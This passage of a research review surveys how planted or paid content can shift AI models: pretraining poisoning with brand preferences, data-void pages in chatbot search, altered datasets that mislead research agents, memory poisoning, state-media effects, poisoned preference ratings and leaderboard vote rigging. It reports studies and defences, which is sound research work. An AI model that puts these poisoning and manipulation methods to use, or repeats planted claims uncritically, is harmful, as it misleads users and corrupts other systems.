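Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, a claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of the documents, while gibberish like that used by Souly and colleagues survived in 1.2%. Rewriting would therefore stop an attack that depends on gibberish but let through most plainly worded opinions.

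### How far planted comments shift a preference

Graf and colleagues then tested whether such comments change a model. They chose three pairs of rivals (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote short exchanges that favoured the first company in each pair for reasons such as comfort, safety or cost. They trained models from scratch on part of Dolma 3, with the exchanges making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the text. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence that favoured the first company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. An unbiased model would score about 50%.

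The next stage was *instruction tuning*, in which a model learns from example conversations to behave like an assistant. These conversations contained no planted text. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the score before and after this stage.

| Model size (parameters) | Before tuning, 0.001% planted | Before tuning, 0.1% planted | After tuning, 0.001% planted | After tuning, 0.1% planted |
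|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, the biggest model preferred the first company 52.5% of the time without planted text and 71.5% with the most. After tuning, the two largest models kept less than 15% of this shift, while the smallest kept about 40%. With the smallest amount of planted text, the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept about a fifth, but this remaining shift was only 2.3 points, which could easily be noise in a test with 20 questions per pair of companies.

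The format of the planted text also mattered. The figures in the table come from exchanges laid out like a chat transcript. When Graf and colleagues removed the speaker labels so that the text looked more like ordinary writing, the shift was about as large before tuning, but after tuning it disappeared in the largest model. This is encouraging because a paid article would not have speaker labels.

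This does not show that commercial chatbots are safe, since they are much larger than 1.3 billion parameters and their developers tune them differently. Souly and colleagues call earlier findings on persistence inconclusive. In one study, gibberish triggers lasted through tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In another, larger models were more likely than smaller ones to keep a planted behaviour, whereas Graf and colleagues saw the reverse with preferences.

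### The number of planted texts or their share

The economic models did not settle whether the number of planted texts or their share of the training data matters, and so whether adding honest sources protects a model. Results from Graf and colleagues allow a rough check, because their larger models were trained on more text and therefore on more planted text at the same percentage. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were both trained on somewhat more than a quarter of a million *tokens* (words or parts of words) of planted text. The planted share was ten times smaller for the larger model, yet the preference shifted by 11.1 points, compared with 9.5 for the smaller one. Here too, the amount of planted text seems to have mattered more than its share, although larger models may also learn more from each example.

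However, most of the corpus had nothing to do with Citroën or Renault. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested what happens when a model is trained on both true and false statements about the same subject. They continued training Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 simple facts. Some statements were true and others were false, such as that the capital of France is Marseille.

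| Share of statements that were false | Answers that repeated the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or more | More than 55% |

With no true statements, the largest model gave the false answer about 64% of the time. Its other answers were correct or unclear.

The number of false statements rose along with their share, so the table alone cannot separate their effects. But when all the statements were false, answers had visibly begun to change after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. With half of them false, the models had been trained on about six times that much false text by the end, and most answers still did not repeat it, apparently because the true statements counteracted the false ones.

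Both sets of results could be explained if text that contradicts a planted claim weakens its effect and unrelated text does not. If so, the size of the corpus offers little protection, and a subject with four genuine pages is much easier to corrupt than one with four thousand. Neither experiment tested this directly by varying the number of genuine documents on a question while keeping the number of planted ones fixed. *Layer of Truth* also used unusually concentrated training data, all of it about the 52 facts.

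### Planted pages in search answers

Retrieval is easier to test than training, because researchers can publish a page and see whether commercial chatbots use it. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) studied *data voids*, subjects that few or no reliable pages cover. In its example, a parent asks a chatbot whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for a child, and the only pages about Ulvexa come from someone who wants to sell it.

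Researchers set up 56 data voids, published one page for each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page or its content appeared in 31% of the answers, usually with a citation. Only 26.8% of the content that the chatbots cited or used came with a warning. Sceptical questions helped slightly, and no chatbot did much better than the others.

The website mattered more. Guerra and colleagues put some pages on established sites, some on new sites they had submitted to search engines, and some on new sites they left for search engines to find. In the first two groups, the planted material appeared in 42.3% of answers. If the three groups were the same size, it appeared in only about 8% of answers in the third. Someone who pays the owner of an established site to plant material gets this advantage without building up a site.

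Liu and colleagues also found that where something was posted mattered more than how often. They invented a concept that appeared nowhere on the web and posted about it on sites that AI search engines often cite. Within seven days, eight of the ten search engines in the study had cited the posts. In matched comparisons, a single article on a much-cited site outweighed more than twenty posts on less-cited ones. Forty posts on the researchers' own blog produced no citation within a week.

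They also paid a real vendor $14 to publish 13 posts about an invented research topic. Within an hour, one search engine had cited a post and repeated details the researchers had put in it as markers. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to paid placement, though the money bought posting and not the use of anyone's reputation. *GEOHunter* (2026) describes a network in China that sells such articles to real clients.

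In both studies, the planted pages had almost no competition, and the questions were about exactly the subject the researchers had planted. A parent who asked about supplements in general might never hear of Ulvexa, so Liu and colleagues do not claim that anyone can reliably control answers on a subject of their choice. The experiments show that one page can supply an answer when few other pages cover the subject, but they do not show that it can outweigh honest pages.

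### Altered datasets and research agents

Scientists increasingly use *AI agents*, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to find data, analyse it and write up the results. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested whether an altered dataset could lead such agents to a false conclusion. They quote a 1969 memo from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, "Doubt is our product", and note that companies used to need scientists willing to put their names on ghostwritten papers. With an altered dataset, an honest scientist can publish the false result without knowing it is false.

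The researchers took real datasets on five subjects and made two altered versions of each that supported opposite conclusions. In the original European data, for example, immigration and fertility rates were not strongly correlated. One altered version linked falling fertility to rising immigration, and the other linked it to falling immigration. One researcher altered the data while another independently wrote the research questions, which did not mention any dataset. They then ran three agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, 450 times in all.

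The agents retrieved the altered dataset in 84% of runs. Their final reports presented the planted conclusion without any caveat in 49.56% of runs, and they noticed the manipulation in 6%. Gemini CLI was misled most often (62% of its runs), followed by Claude Code (55.3%) and Codex (31.3%). The agents accepted the two opposite conclusions about equally often, so they were not just repeating something they had learned in training. Some agents that found both versions questioned the genuine study's methods and accepted the altered one.

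The altered datasets never became public. The agents searched with a tool that the researchers had built, which made private files look public. An agent searching the open web might find such a file less easily. The result depends heavily on whether the agent retrieves the file, because Gyevnár and colleagues found that whether an agent was misled depended more on which data it retrieved than on how critically it was instructed to think in the question.

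A second set of 450 runs tested two defences. Telling the agent to behave like a rigorous scientist reduced the rate of full success to 16.67%. Making the agent check each dataset's origin and compare it with other datasets reduced that rate to zero, although agents still used the altered data in 40% of runs. Some of these checks rely on reputation, such as whether other papers cite the dataset, so data from a respected scientist who had taken money would pass them. The most useful warning signs were conflicts with other datasets and odd statistical patterns, which do not depend on the author's name.

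### Comments that end up in an agent's memory

Personal AI agents can keep notes between tasks, so a biased opinion an agent reads today could affect its advice next month. In *MEMORY Wins All*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2027) tested this on a private copy of a social network. They planted comments favouring a brand, a politician or a rumour, had an agent summarize the discussions, and later asked it for recommendations and opinions. The answers agreed with the planted bias 91% to 99% of the time on average, depending on the model, compared with 10% to 42% without the planted comments.

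These results also required the user to install an add-on, supplied by the attacker, that picked out the planted comments and saved them in the agent's memory. In a test with one model, Seo and colleagues removed the features that did this, and the answers agreed with the bias only 3% to 22% of the time, no more than they would expect without an attack. Ordinary comments got lost among the many others. Paying people to post opinions would therefore probably not have been enough to influence this agent.

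As with the data voids, planted text had the most influence where the model had little other information. When the planted notes supported well-known conspiracy theories, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went along with them in 28% of answers, but this rose to 63% when the researchers replaced the famous names with invented ones. A filter that checked new notes before the agent saved them caught 82.1% of the planted ones and wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless ones.

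### What a respected author would change

The main gap in this evidence is that none of these experiments used writing by a respected person who was paid to change it. The next section describes a closer case, in which researchers continued training a model on real Chinese state media.

A paid author would have some advantages over the planted comments. Her article would be the main text of its page on an established site, other people might quote it, and search engines might already rank her highly. But a payer would struggle to get enough articles out of respected authors. For the largest model that Graf and colleagues tested, even the lowest dose amounts to around ten thousand comments of average length. Those comments were also blunt and nearly identical in form, while respected authors would probably hedge. The experiments don't show whether an article that calls a solvent "less harmful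 than once feared" would influence a model less than one that calls it safe, or more because it sounds reasonable.

These studies also tested only the effect of adding text. None removed true pages to see how a model's answers changed, so they don't cover a payer who persuades four site owners to say nothing about a defect. Researchers could test omission safely by training two small models on the same corpus, one of them without the few pages that report some obscure fact.

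### Whether models discount unreliable sources

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models give less weight to sources with a poor record, as a sensible reader would. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a particular news outlet had given a different number, and asked again. They repeated this about 670,000 times with 13 models and 132 outlets of varying quality.

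The models hardly distinguished between reliable and unreliable outlets. Given one of each, a model changed its answer more for the reliable outlet 51% or 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. An outlet's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, although both effects were tiny. Larger and newer models resisted false numbers better but were no better at judging sources. The newest model tested was GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, so current models may do better.

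Not knowing which outlets were reliable was only part of the problem. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate an outlet's reliability, the ratings agreed moderately well with those of experts. Asking for the rating first made the models respond more to reliability, but the effect remained small. Telling models to ignore an unreliable source doesn't fully work either. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models a reliable and an unreliable source and instructed them to ignore the unreliable one when writing a summary. In one comparison, the unreliable source still influenced 43% of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

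In other experiments, the prompt states how accurate a source is. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Google's small model Gemma adopted a wrong answer in 1.3% of cases when the source's stated accuracy was 20%, and in 58.6% when it was 90%. GPT-5.4's behaviour changed comparatively little with the stated figure, and Qwen3-32B followed sources of low and high stated accuracy about equally often. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that versions of Gemma and Qwen moved towards a source's answer even when its stated accuracy was 0%, which is a good reason to choose a different answer.

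Models may do better when they have direct access to a source's record. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites an experiment in which models learned how far to trust others from a history of past exchanges. A chatbot that looks up a web page usually has no such history for the page's author.

Better judgement of sources would help against some kinds of manipulation but could make others worse. An AI model that gave little weight to unknown websites would be harder to influence through an invented think tank like Hanover. But if it gave more weight to reporters with excellent records, there would be more reason to bribe them. In Alonso and Padró i Miquel's model, readers protect themselves differently, by being suspicious of any message that a captor would want to plant. To do the same, a chatbot would have to consider who benefits from a claim as well as how reliable its source has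 been, and none of these experiments tested that.

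## Audits of the answers that deployed models give

In the experiments above, researchers planted the text themselves. Auditors instead question the chatbots that the public uses and look for signs that someone's text has influenced the answers. They can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, so they have to infer where an answer came from.

The most thorough attempt is by Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026). Over six studies, they asked whether governments that control their own press also influence chatbots made by American companies.

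### Government scripts in a Chinese corpus

China's Publicity Department, the Communist Party office that supervises the media, writes scripts for some newspaper articles. Both party and commercial newspapers print them, and readers of the commercial papers may take them for the paper's own reporting. If a commercial paper cannot safely refuse to print them, this is source capture by pressure.

Waight and colleagues collected 530,694 scripted articles and 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official doctrine. In the first study, they searched CulturaX, an open training corpus built from Common Crawl, for documents that shared long runs of words with these articles. About 3.1 million of its 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) did. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

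The 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents that come from Chinese Wikipedia. The comparison is uneven because it includes copies of state text anywhere on the web but only pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copies of Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked all those sites would still collect most of the copies. An article that someone has paid for could likewise enter a corpus through copies on sites the payer never approached.

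The second study tested what commercial models had memorised. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were especially distinctive of the state articles and gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first half of each phrase. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the corpus. This is good evidence that the text reached the models, which is the third step of the chain. The percentages don't estimate how much state media the models have memorised overall, because the researchers chose phrases that a model would be likely to remember.

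### Adding the articles to a model

For the third study, Waight and colleagues continued training Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta that had learned from very little Chinese text. They trained one version on scripted articles, a second on other state-controlled news about the same topics from the same period, and a third on random Chinese web pages that did not match the state articles. They then gave every version the same instruction tuning in English. GPT-4o compared these versions' answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version that had received only the instruction tuning.

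After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, where no change would have given 50%. An answer could be more favourable without praising the government. Some answers reversed completely. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China a democratic country, while the version trained on 64,000 random web pages still called it an autocracy.

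This is the only one of the six studies in which researchers changed the training text and measured the result, so it provides the strongest evidence of cause and effect. The shift also persisted after instruction tuning, unlike most of the preference for Citroën or Boeing that Graf and colleagues planted in their larger models.

The effect may be smaller in a commercial model, though. Waight and colleagues trained Llama on the scripted articles last, just before tuning, and later text tends to overwrite what a model learned earlier. A developer would normally mix such articles with the rest of the training data. Llama's training data also contained little other Chinese text to counteract them. The researchers say they don't know how closely their procedure resembles commercial training, and they offer the result as a plausible mechanism.

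Most private payers would also struggle to afford so many articles. A government can order 6,400, but a company paying the $5,000 that *El Tío* charged for a full page would spend $32 million on them.

### The same question in two languages

The added articles affected answers in Chinese more than answers in most other languages. If commercial models had learned from similar articles, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, GPT-3.5 answered 70 questions about China in both languages. The researchers translated the answers so that nine human raters could compare each pair in one language without knowing which answer was originally in Chinese. The raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

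When a language model judged the answers, the gap was wider in larger models. The Chinese answer was more favourable 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, against 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese. The fifth study found the same pattern in answers about China, using questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

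The sixth study covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Four models answered 4,941 questions about these countries' governments and leaders, in the local language and in English. The local-language answer was more often the more favourable one in countries with less press freedom. In countries with a free press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or the local-language answers were slightly more critical.

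By the time *Nature* published the article, OpenAI and Anthropic had retired these models, so the researchers repeated their analyses with the latest versions of ChatGPT and Claude and added DeepSeek and Grok. They report in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that the findings held, including in a test of GPT-5.5 across 38 countries.

### Other reasons for the difference

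The audits show that the language of a question changes the answer, but they don't show why. People who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China, whatever the Publicity Department does. In the Llama experiment, training on random web pages also made the model's answers more favourable, though less so than training on the scripted articles did. Censorship removes criticism from ordinary pages too, so a model's answers could favour a government either because the model learned from planted praise or because criticism never appeared online. The comparison of 37 countries cannot separate these two causes.

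Tuning is another possible cause. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested four open models fine-tuned from the same base model for different language communities. They asked about ten disputed wartime narratives, such as Russia's denial of atrocities at Bucha. The model adapted for Ukrainians resisted Russian disinformation least when the questions were in Russian, while the one adapted for Russians rejected it most strongly. Since all four shared a base, these differences must come from what developers did afterwards.

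Developers may also pay less attention to the languages of countries without a free press, such as Turkmen and Tajik. If careless tuning simply made answers in these languages more flattering, the answers should flatter foreign governments too. Waight and colleagues asked about the United States and China in the same languages and did not find the link with press freedom. They admit that no single study settles the matter but argue that state control of the press best explains the results of all six. This is convincing for China, because they found the text in a corpus, got commercial models to reproduce it and changed a model by adding it to the training data. For the other countries, the argument rests on a correlation.

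The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1, made by a Chinese company that China's government regulates directly. Its answers were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions. Control over a developer may therefore affect a model's answers much more than control over the sources.

The scripted articles target Chinese newspaper readers. *Good Authority* reports no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence language models, although it predicts future attempts. Its findings therefore concern a side effect of controlling the press. The paper suggests that other institutions could have a similar effect if they publish a lot, always phrase their ideas the same way and use a language that few outsiders write in. A smaller test with national vaccine schedules supports this. A solvent maker publishing in English would meet at most the condition of consistent phrasing.

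### The dispute over the Pravda network

Researchers have long suspected Russia of deliberately targeting chatbots. The Pravda network is a group of websites that copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), it had about 150 sites and published 3.6 million articles in 2024. One of its English sites averaged 955 visitors a month, which suggests that its articles weren't written for people. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

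NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network and published the results in March 2025. A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran their own test and got a very different result (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025).

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Different questions | 45 | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
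| Answers that repeated or supported a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The two audits found links to Pravda sites at fairly similar rates. Their results differ mainly on the fourth step of the chain, whether the answers adopted the claims, and much of that difference comes from how the questions were asked and the answers scored.

NewsGuard tested each claim in three ways: it asked whether the claim was true ("innocent"), asked a question that assumed it was true ("leading"), and tried to get the chatbot to write misinformation ("malign"), sometimes with instructions for evading its safeguards. A chatbot that complies with a malign request has failed, but the user supplied the falsehood, so the failure doesn't show that the Pravda network influenced the chatbot. The 33.55% combines all three kinds of question.

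One leading question was why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. He hadn't, and the app was never available in Ukraine, but six of the ten chatbots explained the supposed ban. Alyukov and colleagues reused the claim but asked whether he had banned the app. Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), records no links to Pravda sites in the answers to that question.

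NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a note of caution. It tested several smaller chatbots that the other audit left out. The dates may matter too, because the other audit took place on April 22, almost seven weeks after NewsGuard's report. By then developers could have responded, and the chatbots could find news coverage that debunked some of the claims.

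A third is therefore too high an estimate for people who ask neutral questions. The 5% figure is also uncertain, because Alyukov and colleagues put the same 13 questions to each chatbot eight times, and another 13 might have given a quite different result. Gemini supported the false claims in 13.5% of its answers.

### Subjects with few good pages

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite Pravda sites because of data voids, which are subjects that reliable pages hardly cover. Of the 34 answers that linked to the Pravda network, 14 responded to NewsGuard's questions and 20 to questions about details found only in Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. None responded to the three questions about claims that reputable media had widely debunked. They reason that if the network had corrupted the models generally, the links should have appeared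 in answers to all kinds of questions.

That reasoning is sound for retrieval but weaker for training. A model that absorbed a false claim during training could repeat it without linking to anything, so counting links would not detect it. The low rate of false answers is better evidence that training had little effect.

Data voids don't rule out manipulation either. When someone invents an event, nobody else has written about it, so the lie creates its own void. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates the risk of disinformation on news sites, gives an example in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Russian state media reported the capture of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says this never happened, and mainstream media didn't cover it. When asked about the village in one test, the model from the French company Mistral answered that Russia had taken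 it.

Guerra and colleagues list other ways to create or exploit a void. A propagandist can coin a term and be the only one using it, or publish in the first hours after a mass shooting, before officials have said much. Different search wordings can also lead to different pages. In 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" returned separate results about the same scandal.

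Suppression can also create a void. If a manufacturer pays the only four sites with information about a defect not to publish it, a chatbot might base its answer on a single page the manufacturer published. None of these audits tested that combination.

### How the newer results differ

The largest audit so far, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, December 2026), used an automated system to write 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. The system put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions on propaganda themes agreed with the propaganda, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view of events also cast doubt on it.

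GDI chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage and found the opposite. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated a false or disputed claim in about 70% of 128 answers, but they did not always endorse it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim far more often. Chance also had a large effect on the answers. When the researchers asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, it sometimes stated the capture as fact and sometimes said there was no evidence for it.

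Both results can be true, because thousands of reporters write about the subjects in one audit and hardly any write about those in the other. Most other audits from 2026 found results between these two. The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a Russian propaganda group under EU sanctions. The models supported or amplified the claims in about one in six of the 3,000 answers and rebutted them in 52%, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported that 11 chatbots had repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time in January.

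Few of these audits compare chatbots with what people would use instead. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) made that comparison in July, in a test run with NewsGuard that used no malign prompts. Six chatbots answered 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran, and on average they debunked about three quarters of the stories. They failed less often than search engines, which were counted as failing when the only relevant results on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories.

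Removing the propaganda sites may not fix the answers. After GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches, they appeared in the results for only one of 34 answers, down from 30. But about as many answers agreed with the false claims as before (10 and 13 of the 34, too few to show a difference). Blocking a site doesn't supply an accurate page in its place, and other sites may have repeated the same claim.

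### Mass publishing and capture

The Pravda network publishes on its own sites, as Clock Tower X did for Israel, so it doesn't have to capture an independent source.

This limits what the Pravda audits can show about capture. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that by 2025 the network had grown to nearly 300 sites and 6.3 million articles a year. Yet it has had little visible effect on chatbots' answers about subjects that reputable sites also cover. A respected newspaper that secretly took money would be one of those reputable sites, and a chatbot might use its article even with many others to choose from. The low rates that Greene and Shapiro found are therefore no reason to think that capturing a good source would fail.

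Some of the network's material does reach readers through independent people. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes links to the network's sites among Wikipedia's sources and in X's Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts. If a volunteer added such a link without payment or pressure, nobody had corrupted her, but the claim still gained some of Wikipedia's credibility.

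### The few sites that chatbots cite

A few sites receive a large share of the citations in AI search, so a payer can easily draw up a list of targets. Which sites get cited depends partly on cost and access. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points out that leading newspapers in democracies usually charge readers or block AI crawlers, while state media from Qatar, Russia, Turkey and China are free. A payer who captured a free site might therefore reach more chatbots than one who captured a more prestigious paper behind a paywall.

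Legal bans don't necessarily keep a source out of chatbots. The EU has blocked the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik since 2022, but The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that a Reporters Without Borders investigation found most chatbots still gave users access to content from sanctioned Russian outlets.

FDD (2026) counted citations because researchers have no common standard for measuring bias. But citations are an imperfect record of what influenced an answer. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so GDI had to infer the sources from the text. NPR cites a study which found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the pages the summaries cited. A captured source could therefore affect an answer without being cited.

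The lists also change quickly. In seven NewsGuard audits up to February 2026, Claude cited Russian state-affiliated media in answer to 4% of typical users' questions. Marchl and colleagues reported that in late April it repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in answer to three of 20 such questions, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. Three answers are too few to establish a trend. Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics, a group that audits algorithms, suggested to Marchl and colleagues that news articles exposing the Pravda network might have helped the network, because links from those articles can raise its sites in search rankings.

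The Decoder reported that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025 and switched to the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. Yet Alyukov and colleagues got almost all their Pravda links from Copilot that April, so it had not stopped for every question. Auditors and anyone paying to influence retrieval can't assume that a site that supplies an answer one month will supply it the next, as Reddit's sudden loss of ChatGPT citations in August 2026 showed.

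## Evidence on corrupted human feedback and evaluation

Human ratings go straight to the developer, without passing through the crawler and filters that screen web pages. Far fewer people supply ratings than write web pages, so each judgement has more influence. Contractors do much of this work, and an outsider who finds them can offer to pay them for dishonest ratings.

A rating only changes which kinds of answer the model tends to give. Unlike an article, it adds no new claim for the model to learn.

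### How a few reversed comparisons change a score

Training fits a reward model's scores to the raters' choices. The usual formula, from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. If training used only how often each answer won, the best-fitting d would be the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to its losses.

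Suppose 20 raters compare two answers about a solvent, one warning of kidney damage and the other calling the solvent safe. The table shows what happens as a briber gets some of them to reverse their choices, first when honest raters are divided and then when they mostly agree.

| Choices reversed | Divided raters: votes for warning–safe | Score gap | Agreed raters: votes for warning–safe | Score gap |
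|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12–8 | +0.41 | 18–2 | +2.20 |
| 1 | 11–9 | +0.20 | 17–3 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 10–10 | 0 | 16–4 | +1.39 |
| 3 | 9–11 | −0.20 | 15–5 | +1.10 |

Each reversal changes the margin between the two answers by two, because it takes a win from one and gives it to the other. Three reversals make the reward model prefer the answer that calls the solvent safe when the raters are divided, but it would take nine when they agree. A briber therefore gets the most for the money on questions that honest people disagree about, where an odd verdict also looks least suspicious.

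A real reward model learns which features of answers raters like, rather than keeping a separate tally for each answer. Reversals that all favour reassuring answers about one solvent could therefore also affect the scores of answers about other solvents. Honest ratings of other safety warnings would counteract the effect of the reversals.

### False facts from users' votes

Researchers have been deliberately altering preference data since at least 2023. *Best-of-Venom* (2024), for example, tested an attack that adds false comparisons to the training data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) write that most earlier work changed a model's style or planted a hidden trigger, and usually assumed an attacker who controls both the prompt and the answer. A bribed rater who only compares answers has less control.

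Hillel and colleagues gave their attacker even less access, only that of an ordinary user who can prompt the model and click thumbs up or thumbs down. Developers often train on such votes as well as on paid ratings. Because users can't write the model's answers, the simulated user asked the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and voted for the false one when it came up. One of the false statements was that an invented animal called a wag lives in the African jungle.

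The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 200 malicious examples mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones. They then tested it by having it choose between a true and a false option and by asking it open-ended questions.

| Planted content | False option chosen before | False option chosen after | Open-ended answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 5% | 51–65% | Back to the original answers |
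| False financial news | 34% | 81% | Back to the original answers |
| Insecure computer code | Lower (figure not given) | 53% | 60% insecure |

The two-option test overstates how well the attack would work in normal use, because people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between a fact and a falsehood. In open-ended answers, false facts began to appear only with many more malicious examples. When 5,000 of 10,000 examples were malicious, the model repeated the planted content in 16% of answers.

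Insecure code was easier to induce. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write both the safe and the unsafe version, so the votes only had to change which one it was more likely to produce. If that is right, bribing raters would be a poor way to teach a chatbot a new falsehood, but would work better for shifting it toward the more favorable of the ways it already describes a product.

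The results depended heavily on the attacker's access. When the researchers put the false answers directly into the training data, the model repeated them in 93% of open-ended answers. A contractor hired to write example answers would have that access, unlike one who only compares other people's answers.

Most of these results come from a training method that uses single up or down votes. With *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a common alternative that trains on pairs of answers, the paper reports figures of only 11% when the model chose between two options and 5% in open-ended answers. It calls the effects comparable, which seems to overstate the similarity. Both models the researchers trained were small, and commercial services may have safeguards that outsiders can't test.

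### How many ratings an attacker needs

Adding more ordinary feedback did little to protect the model. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, it still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues think this is because ordinary votes are about other subjects and so don't counteract the planted claim. Souly and colleagues similarly found that the number of planted documents mattered more than their share of the data.

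Mathematical work seems to conflict with this experiment. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a proof that the number of false comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. The two results may be compatible, because the proof concerns steering the model's behaviour as a whole, while the experiment changed the model's answers on a few subjects that had hardly any honest votes. The mathematical work also relies on simplified models. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), which analyses added comparisons, leaves open whether such attacks are feasible in general.

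An attacker can also reverse existing ratings, as a bribed rater would. In the simplified setting of *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, each reversal shifts the training by an amount the attacker can calculate in advance, so the attacker can pick the few that matter most. But the attacker has to see the whole dataset to do this. A rater sees only her own comparisons, while a data manager at a vendor might see all of them, so bribing one manager could be worth more than bribing dozens of raters.

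Defences are at an early stage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026) still described protection against carefully chosen reversals of preference labels as a gap in the research, and proposed versions of DPO designed to withstand a limited number of them.

### Votes on public leaderboards

Votes also decide which models the public considers best. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one before learning their names. Someone who wants to promote a particular model must first recognise its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that, with well-chosen prompts, a simple program that counted the words in an answer could identify most of the tested models with over 95% accuracy.

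The researchers then added simulated dishonest votes to a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million real votes. The attacker voted only when the program identified the target model. Most conversations ended without a vote because that model was seldom one of the two on screen.

| Model | Change in rank | Dishonest votes | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
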